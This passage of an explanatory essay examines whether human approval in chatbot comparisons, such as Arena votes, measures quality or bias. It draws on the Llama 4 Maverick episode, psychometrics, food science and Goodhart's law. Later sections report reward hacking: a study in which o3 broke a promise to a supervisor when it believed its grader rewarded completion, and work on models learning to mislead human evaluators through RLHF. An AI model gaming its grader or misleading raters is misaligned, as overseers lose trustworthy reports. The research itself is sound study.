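# Rater approval in subjective quality comparisons: a bias to remove or the quality itself

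## What a vote between two answers measures

Developers and researchers often evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking people to pick the better of two answers to the same request, or to rate each answer for a quality such as empathy, style or helpfulness. The favourable votes, choices and ratings form a record of rater approval. Evaluators disagree about what that record shows. Some treat the appeal of a likeable answer as a bias and try to subtract its effect before they assess quality. Others reply that when someone asks for comfort or pleasant prose, being liked by the reader is most of what quality could mean.

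The best-known record of such votes belongs to Arena (earlier Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public website that grew out of research at UC Berkeley and has collected votes since April 2023. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June 2026 every major AI lab used its leaderboard and its paid evaluation service was earning $100 million a year. In April 2025, a dispute over the leaderboard was about what the votes mean.

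### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Early that month Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. In the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 points on the leaderboard. That put it in second place, according to The Decoder (2025), a technology news site. Testers then noticed that the model people had voted on was different from the one they could download. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation.

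In a statement published on 8 April and quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head contests. According to The Decoder, the customized model's answers in these contests were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators also had raters vote on the unmodified Maverick, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

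The complaint seems strange at first, because Meta had tuned a model for human preference, which is what the leaderboard uses to rank models. Training for what a test measures isn't in itself cheating. The leaderboard's operators see nothing wrong with such training in general. In a reply to critics soon afterwards, reported by The Decoder, they wrote that when testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

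There are two separate objections here, and the first is about disclosure. Readers of the leaderboard thought second place belonged to a model they could download, but it belonged to a different one. Meta had not exactly hidden this. The entry's name contained the word "Experimental", and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, but nothing warned readers that the result did not belong to the public model. On leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The leaderboard's present rules address this objection. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires the developer of a model scored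 before its general release to confirm in writing that the tested and public models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The rule does not limit tuning for votes.

The other objection, about validity, is that the votes did not show that the tuned model was good. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before the Llama 4 release, and they argue that such practices lead developers to fit their models to the leaderboard "rather than general model quality".

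If Meta had released the tuned version to everybody, under its own name and with a full account of the tuning, the first objection would not apply, but the second still would. If the secret version had instead won its votes by making fewer mistakes, readers would still have been misled about what they were downloading, but the votes would have measured something everyone calls quality.

The drop from 2nd to 32nd cannot settle the second objection, because it shows only that tuning changed votes. Whether voters were getting better answers, or only answers they liked better (if there is a difference), depends on what a vote measures. Rank also exaggerates the difference between the two versions, since score gaps between models are often marginal, as The Decoder cautions. Length and formatting probably don't fully explain the drop, because the tuned version fell only to fifth place under style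 control, a statistical adjustment that removes their estimated effect.

### From votes to scores

On Chatbot Arena (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any request, and two models picked by the site answer it side by side, without their names. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway it. The site does not tell visitors what "better" should mean. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison because it needs no shared grading scheme, which they thought would be too hard to apply across so many different people.

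Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separate the quality a voter perceives in each answer from the threshold an answer must reach for that voter to find it acceptable. If neither answer reaches the threshold, the vote is "both are bad"; otherwise the answer with the higher perceived quality wins. For fourteen pairs of models that did not change between 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among the votes on these pairs that picked a winner, the stronger model's win rate showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which answer was better. A win therefore shows that a person liked one answer more than the other, but not whether they thought either was any good.

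To turn many such wins into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength score. Write b_A and b_B for the scores of models A and B. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_A − b_B)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.58 gives the higher-scoring model a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.56), or about 64%. The computer searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Published leaderboards rescale the scores so that a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. On that scale, a lead of 0.58 is about 100 points, so a model with a 100-point lead still loses more than a third of its decisive contests against the other model.

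Giving each model a single score is a strong assumption, because the scores of A and B then determine how often A should beat B, even if the two have never met. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption fails for similar models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive contests, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The explanation from choice theory is that people compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ, so the better one wins more reliably. This is a statistical error, and correcting it barely changes the order of the leaderboard. Another statistical error arises when a developer tests many variants and publishes only the highest score, which is partly luck. Arena estimates that gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.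 An 11-point gain raises the expected win rate in an even contest from 50% to 51.6%. Singh and colleagues think the advantage is much larger. Both sides would still call it an error, and the harder disagreement would remain even if every score were exact.

### Constructs, proxies and criteria

Psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots, and their vocabulary is useful here. A construct is an attribute that people want to measure but can't observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or empathy. A proxy is something they measure instead because it usually goes together with the construct. A criterion is an independent outcome used to check the measure. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), an employer who has applicants manipulate blocks hopes the score predicts something else the employer cares about, and later job performance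 can serve as the criterion. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. Cronbach and Meehl thought it indispensable when no single criterion is accepted as fully adequate.

For some requests, a criterion is easy to find. The answer to 17 times 24 is 408, so if most voters prefer a friendly, nicely laid out 398, most voters are wrong. A request for a few kind words after a parent's death last week, or for a short poem about the sea, has no single correct answer. One could ask the bereaved person a month later whether the words had helped, but that criterion would be noisy, and voting sites do not collect it. For the poem, it is hard to say what the criterion would be other than somebody's judgement of the poem. Many real requests are mixtures. A frightened question about a symptom calls for both correct facts and tact,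 and voters give a single verdict on the two together.

Chiang and colleagues compared the crowd's votes with expert raters' votes and found good agreement. This check is useful, particularly where experts can catch factual mistakes. But when the user asked for comfort, the check compares one group's approval with another's.

Much of the trouble comes from variation in scores that has nothing to do with the construct, which the psychologist Samuel Messick called construct-irrelevant variance in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Pupils who know their history but read poorly can score badly on a history test written in difficult prose, and pupils who don't know it can score well if a badly written question gives away the answer. If votes are supposed to measure accuracy, emoticons that win votes raise scores in a similarly irrelevant way. But somebody has to decide what is irrelevant,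 which Messick called "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in explaining mathematics is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what is tested when the construct is what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power", which includes communication. Emoticons might likewise be noise in a measure of accuracy and a legitimate part of a measure of warmth.

A vote is valid or invalid only as a measure of something in particular, and the operators of voting sites differ in what they say it measures. The French government's arena, described in *compar:IA* (2026), presents its ranking as a picture of relative user preferences rather than task performance, and warns that the result depends on who votes and what they ask. The votes support this modest claim almost by definition. LMArena has also said that its leaderboard shows which models "people genuinely prefer",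 but in its reply to Singh and colleagues it argued that any sizeable gain in score "has to come from substantial model improvements". This second claim is about quality, and it needs evidence beyond the votes. Benchmarks often lack such evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, most of which do not rely on human ratings, and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

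### When approval becomes the training target

Votes also shape the models. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher on the reward model. According to Bakshi and colleagues, most reward models use the same Bradley-Terry formula as the leaderboard, but with scores for answers instead of competitors. Any chatbot trained this way is to some extent customised for human preference. Meta's entry took this customisation further than the industry already had, so it matters whether optimising for human preference is a good thing.

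### Three views of approval

On one view, rater approval is the quality itself. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image-generating models, calls real users' preference for a model's outputs "the ultimate measure" of the model, though a sentence later it calls votes a proxy for user satisfaction. On this view, the tuned Maverick deserved its place because people typed their own requests, read both answers without knowing which model had written each, and preferred Maverick's. Meta's offence, then, was to advertise that model and release a different one.

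Others hold that approval is a proxy that is useful until developers start to aim at it. They usually cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that evaluation by preference rewards answers that seem helpful and does little to enforce correctness, honesty or safety. On this view, full disclosure would have made Meta more honest, but it would not have made second place more informative, because nobody had shown that the tuning raised anything except the votes.

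The remaining view accepts approval as evidence, or even as the standard, but only from suitable judges under suitable conditions. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychologist who checks a test of compulsive rigidity against psychiatrists' ratings. The psychologist will report how well the psychiatrists knew the patients and what their qualifications were, because the trait is not supposed to mean "social stimulus value to psychiatrists". On this view, whether Maverick deserved second place would depend on who the voters were, what they knew about their own questions, and whether they had checked the answers. Well-informed readers could vote again on the 2,000 published contests. If they still chose the tuned model's answers, its rank would stand despite the emoticons.

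## The view that approval is the quality being measured

The case for treating approval as the quality itself begins with the meaning of words like "funny." To call a joke funny is to say that it tends to make suitable people laugh, such as people who know the language and get the references. If several such audiences all laugh at a joke, there is no further fact about its funniness that could show them to be mistaken. A thermometer, by contrast, can be wrong, because water has a temperature whether or not anybody measures it. Philosophers call qualities like funniness response-dependent.

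On this view, a comforting message is one that comforts its readers, and pleasant prose is prose that readers enjoy. An evaluator who collects votes on comfort and then subtracts the effect of warmth removes part of what the votes were meant to measure, as would someone who ranked jokes after correcting for laughter.

This argument covers only some qualities. Accuracy is not response-dependent, since 17 times 24 is 408 whatever readers prefer. "Helpful" is harder to place, because people can feel helped by an answer that leaves their problem unsolved. The argument also depends on who counts as "suitable". Laughter from people who missed the references doesn't count for much, and several fields that measure quality by asking people have had to decide whom to ask.

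### Creativity, phone calls and desserts

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out the consensual assessment technique, in which people who know a field rate the creativity of work done in it. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* summarises the rules. The task must be open-ended. The judges need experience in the field, and they work independently, see the products in random order and compare them with each other instead of with a fixed standard. Amabile also recommended separate ratings for qualities such as technique and aesthetic appeal, so that researchers could check whether "creative" meant anything more to the judges than "good".

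A study of jazz musicians, *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Performance*, used the technique to score improvisations. Judges gave each one up to seven points for creativity, comparing it with the other improvisations in the study rather than with solos by masters such as Miles Davis. The paper defends the technique on the grounds that it does not rely on any single theory of creativity and mirrors the way real artistic fields decide what is creative, which is close to the argument from definition. Psychologists still think highly of the technique, and *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* calls it a "gold standard".

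Telecommunications engineers came to a similar position, although they started with objective measures. They could describe a network by its delays and lost packets of data, which they called quality of service. From the 1990s, researchers also wanted to know what users thought of the service, and Timmerer and Hoßfeld trace how the term "quality of experience" developed in *O QoE, Where Art Thou?*. In 2007 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets standards for the industry, defined it as the overall acceptability of a service as the user perceives it. The ITU's 2016 definition is "the degree of delight or annoyance of the user". Lost packets that no caller notices therefore lower a network's quality of service without lowering its quality of experience.

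One of the two ITU definitions is about acceptability, which means that a service is good enough, and the other is about delight, which comes in degrees. Arena's visitors make the first kind of judgement when they vote "both are bad" and something closer to the second when they pick a winner. In 2009 the European standards body ETSI instead defined quality of experience as a measure of user performance, and included objective measures such as task time and errors alongside satisfaction. Defining quality as delight was therefore a choice, and engineers who cared more about whether users finished their tasks could have chosen differently.

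Kilkki (2022) reports in *On the notion of quality of experience* that, in practice, network researchers usually take "quality of experience" to mean satisfaction on the mean opinion score scale. The mean opinion score is an average of people's ratings, commonly from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Software can also estimate the score without asking anyone, and ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* has separate terms for scores from human tests and scores from models. On the approval view, this distinction is vital because the software's estimate is a proxy for people's ratings and can predict them wrongly. A reward model is likewise a proxy for the judgments of human voters.

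An average score of 3 might mean that everyone found the call tolerable, or that half the callers loved it and half hated it. The ITU defines quality by the delight of "the user", but in the second case the average doesn't match any user's experience.

Food science offers the most useful comparison, because it measures liking separately from the product's properties. According to *Role of Sensory Evaluation in Consumer Acceptance of Plant-Based Meat Analogs*, a liking test usually has more than 100 untrained people, screened for whether they use that kind of product. Most often they score each sample on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". A descriptive panel is much smaller. Its members have good palates and long training, and they score the strength of each flavour or texture.

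The Society of Sensory Professionals' *Recommendations for Publications Containing Sensory Data* (2018) says that trained descriptive panelists "should never be used" to determine liking. Ares and Varela give two reasons in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*. Training teaches panelists to set aside their personal preferences and apply specific criteria, and a panel of around ten people could never represent a market. The Society also wants typical consumers in liking tests, and excludes the manufacturer's employees and anyone with extra knowledge of the product.

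This strongly supports the approval view, at least for food. If liking were a crude proxy for a quality that experts could measure better, a company with a trained panel would have no reason to ask the public. Companies ask the public because the experts are answering a different question. Amabile's technique also relies on people's verdicts, but it requires judges who know the field, whereas such knowledge disqualifies someone from judging a dessert.

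Food scientists used to follow a rule that consumers can say what they like but can't reliably describe a product. Ares and Varela think that rule has weakened. In one study they cite, consumers disagreed widely about how creamy a set of vanilla milk desserts was, but their average scores showed the same differences between samples as a trained panel's. Something similar may be true of people who compare chatbot answers. A site could ask them which answer is clearer or warmer as well as which they prefer, and keep the results separate, as food scientists do.

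### Style as delivered value

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, part of a textbook on preference training, Nathan Lambert responds to early critics who dismissed the method as "just style transfer", meaning that it changed little beyond how a model presented information. Lambert accepts much of that description but argues that style is bound up with the information itself, and that it can make a retelling of familiar material a bestseller, as it did with *Sapiens*. Lambert attributes the extremely strong results of Meta's Llama 3 models on Chatbot Arena to a personality that was more fun, succinct and clever than those of other models at the time. If preference training simply makes models more fun, Lambert writes, "that is delivered value".

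Fun is about as response-dependent as funniness, so the argument from definition fits this case well. Lambert also has reservations about style. Many developers used preference training to raise their scores on automatic tests such as AlpacaEval, in which a language model replaces the human judge, without a proportional gain on Arena. The approval view can easily accommodate this, because those developers had optimised a language model's estimate of human approval rather than the approval itself.

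Lambert's warning that too much of this training can damage a model's mathematics and coding is harder to accommodate, because someone voting on a friendly conversation could not notice the damage. Lambert reports that Olmo 3's developers passed over the versions with the best scores on automatic chat tests and chose one that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning. They evidently wanted something that the chat scores did not capture. Lambert also observes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people "evaluating them quickly". If the same people would change their minds on a slower reading, it isn't obvious which verdict measures the value delivered.

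### "Better, in the eyes of the community"

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, has come close to stating the approval view outright. It wrote in 2025 that each model on the site "just has to be better, in the eyes of the community". In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena similarly claimed that any sizeable gain in score must come from "substantial model improvements".

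In its reply, LMArena is right that a lucky score fades as new votes arrive, so any advantage that remains must come from the model. But it then calls that advantage an improvement, which statistics can't justify. The tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked 30 places above the public version because voters preferred its answers, not because of luck. Someone who holds the approval view can say the tuned version was therefore better. Someone who rejects that view will say LMArena has ruled out only one of the ways to win votes without being better.

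LMArena also pointed out that around 70% of the requests on the site each month are new, so developers cannot prepare answers in advance. This is a good defence against memorisation but not against style, because a model can add emoticons and headings to any answer.

Singh and colleagues write that a general benchmark should rank models by "real-world capabilities and preferences". They agree that preferences matter, but disagree with the approval view that preferences are enough.

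### Empathy from the recipient's side

Psychologists have traditionally defined empathy by what happens in the person who gives it, who takes another's perspective and shares their feelings. If a chatbot has no feelings, it has no empathy in this sense, and a high empathy rating for its answers is a mistake.

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) avoids this conclusion by declining to debate whether AI can be empathic. It asks instead whether the people who receive AI's messages feel listened to, understood and cared for, and calls this a recipient-first approach. *What LLMpathy can tell us about received empathy* goes further and suggests that what people perceive in such messages is still "some form" of empathy, which it calls received empathy.

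If received empathy is the quality being measured, the recipient is the natural judge, and the many studies that had third parties rate messages written to somebody else asked the wrong people. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, had 109 office workers rate the empathy of a chatbot's replies in 695 of their own conversations. A single poor reply substantially lowered a user's rating of the whole conversation. When users explained their ratings, they often mentioned expectations that appeared nowhere in the text. An outside reader would not have known those expectations, and so could not have judged whether the chatbot had met them.

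One difficulty for this view is that recipients also respond to who they believe wrote a message. In the studies that *AI-Generated Empathy* reviews, people rated AI-written messages as more empathic than human ones, but rated a message as less empathic when they believed it came from AI. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that this is because empathy from a person is evidence of future closeness and commitment, while an automated message that takes little effort is much weaker evidence. The approval view can reply that recipients judge the whole act, including who performed it. But then a blind comparison between a chatbot and a human writer measures the wrong thing, because outside the laboratory most people know when they are talking to a chatbot. This problem doesn't affect blind comparisons between two chatbots, since neither has a human author.

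*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* raises a different objection, that the value of empathy is not solely up to the recipient. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child recognises it, and therapy can help people who avoid it because they have a low opinion of psychologists. Inzlicht and colleagues could accept both examples, because they never equate feeling cared for with being better off. One danger they list is empathy so unconditional that it validates someone's wish to exploit a partner, and that person might rate the message very highly.

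### Can voters be wrong?

Raters misread answers, get tired and click the wrong button, so their votes can be wrong. The approval view seems to rule this out, because if being better just means being preferred, whoever votes for an answer must be right about it.

Defenders of the view can reply that the quality consists in the audience's stable preferences, and that a single vote is only a noisy sign of them. Suppose 64% of an audience would pick answer A over answer B. If three randomly chosen members vote, the majority will favour B about 30% of the time. With 101 voters, that happens about 0.2% of the time. LMArena treats its own scores this way. When critics objected that the same model had received two scores, 1069 and 1054, it answered that the margins of error, around 20 points or more, overlapped.

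This reply answers the charge as stated, but it overlooks that a 64% win rate can arise in two ways. Everybody may slightly prefer A and vote inconsistently, or 64% of people may firmly prefer A and 36% firmly prefer B. The votes for B are mistakes in the first case but accurate in the second, where "A is better" is true only for some of the audience. The Bradley-Terry score is the same in both cases, and telling them apart would require showing the same people the same answers more than once.

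It also matters which response the disposition produces. ASTM, a standards organisation, warns food researchers that ratings of liking and choices between products do not always give similar results. If people rate one dessert higher but choose the other, a defender of the approval view has to decide which response constitutes quality.

According to this reply, individual voters can be wrong, but a whole audience's settled judgment can't be. That seems acceptable for jokes but not for the friendly answer of 398. A defender can add that the voters must have checked the sum, but that changes the view into the one on which only qualified approval counts.

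### What approval predicts

The other standard complaint is that the view is empty. If "better" means "preferred", then "people prefer the better answer" is true by definition, and a leaderboard shows only which entries raters preferred.

The view that approval is the quality being measured is not a tautology, because people use scores to predict how others will vote, and those predictions can fail. Food scientists have tested such predictions for decades. *Effect of propolis extract addition on some physicochemical, microbiological, and sensory properties*, a study of kefir drinks, quotes the sensory scientists Stone and Sidel as saying that differences in liking are "reproducible with different groups of subjects". Chatbot votes show some of the same stability, since voters kept preferring the stronger models at about the same rate even as they became harder to satisfy. But predictions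 from the scores are sometimes wrong, as they were for the two similar Llama 3 models.

Predictions about individuals are much less reliable. Suh and colleagues had a language model estimate users' empathy ratings from 672 of their conversations. On a five-level scale, its estimates were right 48.7% of the time on average, and their correlation with the users' ratings was 0.369, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. An empathy score averaged over many people may predict the next large group's ratings fairly well but still predict poorly how one grieving person will take a message.

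Successful prediction answers the charge of emptiness, but it does not prove that approval is the quality being measured. A flattering horoscope can please one audience after another, but its popularity is not evidence that it is true or does anyone any good. Blind votes from a reasonable sample of users support the claim that similar users prefer these answers. Showing that the answers help people more requires a criterion based on what happens after the vote, such as a solved problem or a calmer patient. Similarly, food scientists do not treat a dessert's high liking score as a finding about its nutrition. LMArena's "substantial model improvements" are real if they are improvements in how much people like the answers, but the votes alone cannot show that the answers have become more helpful.

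## The view that approval is a proxy, and what optimising it does

Most people who call approval a proxy think it is some evidence of quality. Readers usually prefer correct answers to wrong ones and clear answers to muddled ones, so a chatbot whose answers people like is probably fairly good. They worry that this stops being true once developers train for approval itself.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply Goodhart's law far beyond economics. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a regularity can collapse.

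Regressional Goodhart occurs because an imperfect measure is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest score partly selects for noise. If raters score a hundred condolence messages, the top one is probably good, but its score is probably also partly luck, such as a phrase that happened to please its rater.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes answers outside the range in which anyone has observed the link between measure and goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. Suppose the longer answer was better in every comparison raters made. A reward model trained on those comparisons may always give longer answers higher scores, and a chatbot trained on that reward model will keep adding words long after they stop helping.

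In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, long answers may tend to be good only because well-informed writers have more to say. Being well informed is then a confounder, a common cause of length and quality, and padding an answer makes it longer without making its writer better informed.

In adversarial Goodhart, somebody with a different goal exploits the measure. A leaderboard's operator wants to find the best model, but a developer may only want a high rank. If the developer discovers that emoticons win votes, it can supply them. In an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind the original form of Goodhart's law.

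### Picking the best of 100 answers

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Write an answer's approval as

A = Q + S

where Q is its quality and S its surface appeal, meaning whatever pleases raters without making the answer better. Assume that Q and S are independent and that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A chatbot writes 100 answers to the same request, and somebody has to pick one.

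Someone who could see Q directly would pick the answer with the highest Q. The largest of 100 draws from this bell curve averages 2.51, so that is the best average result possible.

Raters see only A. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and the highest of the 100 approval scores averages 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.55. How much of this is quality? For bell curves, the expected quality of an answer with approval a is

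E[Q | A = a] = a × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(S)) = a / 2

The approval winner therefore has an expected quality of about 1.77, and the other 1.77 of its expected approval is surface appeal. Choosing by approval gives an expected quality 0.74 lower than choosing by quality, but much higher than choosing at random, which gives 0 on average.

If the chatbot writes 10,000 answers instead of 100, the expected quality of the answer with the highest approval still rises, to 2.72. *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore advises people who face only this kind of error to keep choosing the highest score, but to expect its quality to be lower than its score. They can estimate how much lower by using a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that such unavoidable error is irrelevant to Goodhart's law, which people usually invoke when something goes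 unexpectedly wrong.

Quality can fall as raters choose from more answers if some errors are rare but large. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as invented statistics, that adds 10 to its surface appeal and takes 1 from its quality. Among 100 answers there is usually no trick, and the expected quality of the approval winner is about 1.5. Among 10,000 answers there are usually several, one of them almost always wins, and the winner's expected quality drops to about 0.1. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a more general result: when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, approval and quality can be negatively correlated among the top-scoring answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that such failures are harder to anticipate than ordinary noise because the change is sharp.

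All of this assumes that S is contamination. Suppose instead that the goal is Q + S, because the request was for a message that would please its reader. Choosing by approval then achieves the best possible result, 3.55. Someone who ignores surface appeal and chooses by Q gets an answer worth only 2.51, because its S averages 0, so Q is now the wrong measure to use.

Both calculations use the same 100 answers, and more arithmetic can't show which target is right. LMArena has worked on dividing preference into components such as tone, helpfulness, formatting and emotional resonance. Emotional resonance surely belongs in Q when the request is for a letter of condolence, but probably belongs in S when it is for help with a tax return.

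### Four gaps

Critics who call approval only a proxy may be referring to any of four gaps, and people who think approval is the quality itself can agree with them about most of these.

One gap is between what the reward model scores highly and what real raters approve of. A chatbot can score highly with answers that people dislike. This is a failure on every view of approval, because a reward model's score is not anyone's approval.

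The sampled raters can also differ from the audience the answers are for. Paid workers in one country may enjoy a jokey tone that bereaved people elsewhere find unbearable. The approval view defines quality by the response of a suitable audience, so this mismatch is a failure on that view too.

A verdict can also change with use. Someone gives a recipe a thumbs-up on reading it and regrets this when the cake collapses. Defenders of the approval view who appeal to settled preferences, as they do to explain misclicks and careless votes, have to accept that the first verdict was wrong. Defenders can avoid this by equating quality with the immediate reaction, but that seems reasonable for a joke and hardly for a recipe.

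The remaining gap is between approval and benefit. Someone might stay pleased for years with advice that harmed them. A defender of the approval view can say that the votes correctly measured how well the advice was liked, even though it was bad for the person. People who think "better" includes "better for the user" will call this a failure of measurement. This is the only one of the four gaps on which the two views fundamentally disagree. Most of the evidence usually cited against approval concerns the other three, so it shows that approval is difficult to collect, but not that it is the wrong thing to collect.

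### Reward models and graders

Gao and colleagues studied the gap between the reward model and human raters. Because votes from people were too expensive, they replaced the raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

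They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, as in the example above. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model itself, as in ordinary preference training. Write d for the distance that optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started (technically, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions of answers). The gold score R then follows

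best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In the first formula, α drives the early gains and β the later losses. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β it is back where it began. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, say, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

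Regressional error alone could not have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more data also helped. Researchers call the falling part of the curve overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that much the same formula fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. That study used GPT-4, a language model, in place of the judges.

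These curves are strong evidence that a model of approval becomes unreliable when optimised hard, but they can't show that approval itself does, because no person judged the final answers in either study. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot capture a further source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between raters' labels and what people really want.

They also doubted that their models were capable of adversarial Goodhart, in which the model itself manipulates the proxy. Four years later, this looks less remote. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 model was following its users and developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its output. The tests covered several stages of one training run, before any safety training. A model's behaviour looks the same in either case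 when the grader wants what the users and developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each stage on invented documents in which those preferences conflicted. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped.

Both copies then took a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a tool it needs to finish its task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that, late in training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. At an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed would score well.

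On the approval view, a chatbot that aims to please its readers isn't cheating them, just as a comedian who plays for laughs isn't cheating the audience. But the grader in this experiment was software, and its supposed scoring preferences conflicted with the wishes of the people the model worked for. The result therefore concerns the gap between a scoring process and real people, which a defender of approval also wants to close. It does not show that the model would treat a human rater the same way, though a model that can track one judge's preferences can presumably track another's.

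### Raters who miss the errors

Real raters also have weaknesses, which several experiments from 2023 and 2024 documented. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, and edited them where necessary. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The researchers then had 377 crowdworkers compare the answers in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judge a sample of those pairs.

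| Type of answer | Crowd's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, with grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

On this scale, the crowd's scores imply that a full-length correct answer would beat one with major factual errors only about 59% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The experts' scores imply 83%. The crowd even scored the answers with major errors above correct answers half their length. People who wanted help with stress would presumably side with the experts about the coffee, so the crowd was a poor sample of the intended audience, partly because its members had no stake in the questions, whereas visitors to Arena at least ask their own.

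Confident writing makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers overall and another to mark specific errors in them. Refusals lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors much less. The researchers then instructed models to write assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Across all answers, ratings for assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone proves little because, as Hosking and colleagues recognise, good answers may have more to be assertive about. The missed errors are better evidence that assertiveness misleads raters, because factual errors can be checked.

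Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training exploits such weaknesses. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training.) They distinguished three things that people often conflate: whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator approves it, and how the training reward scores it. In one experiment, they used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The chatbot answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

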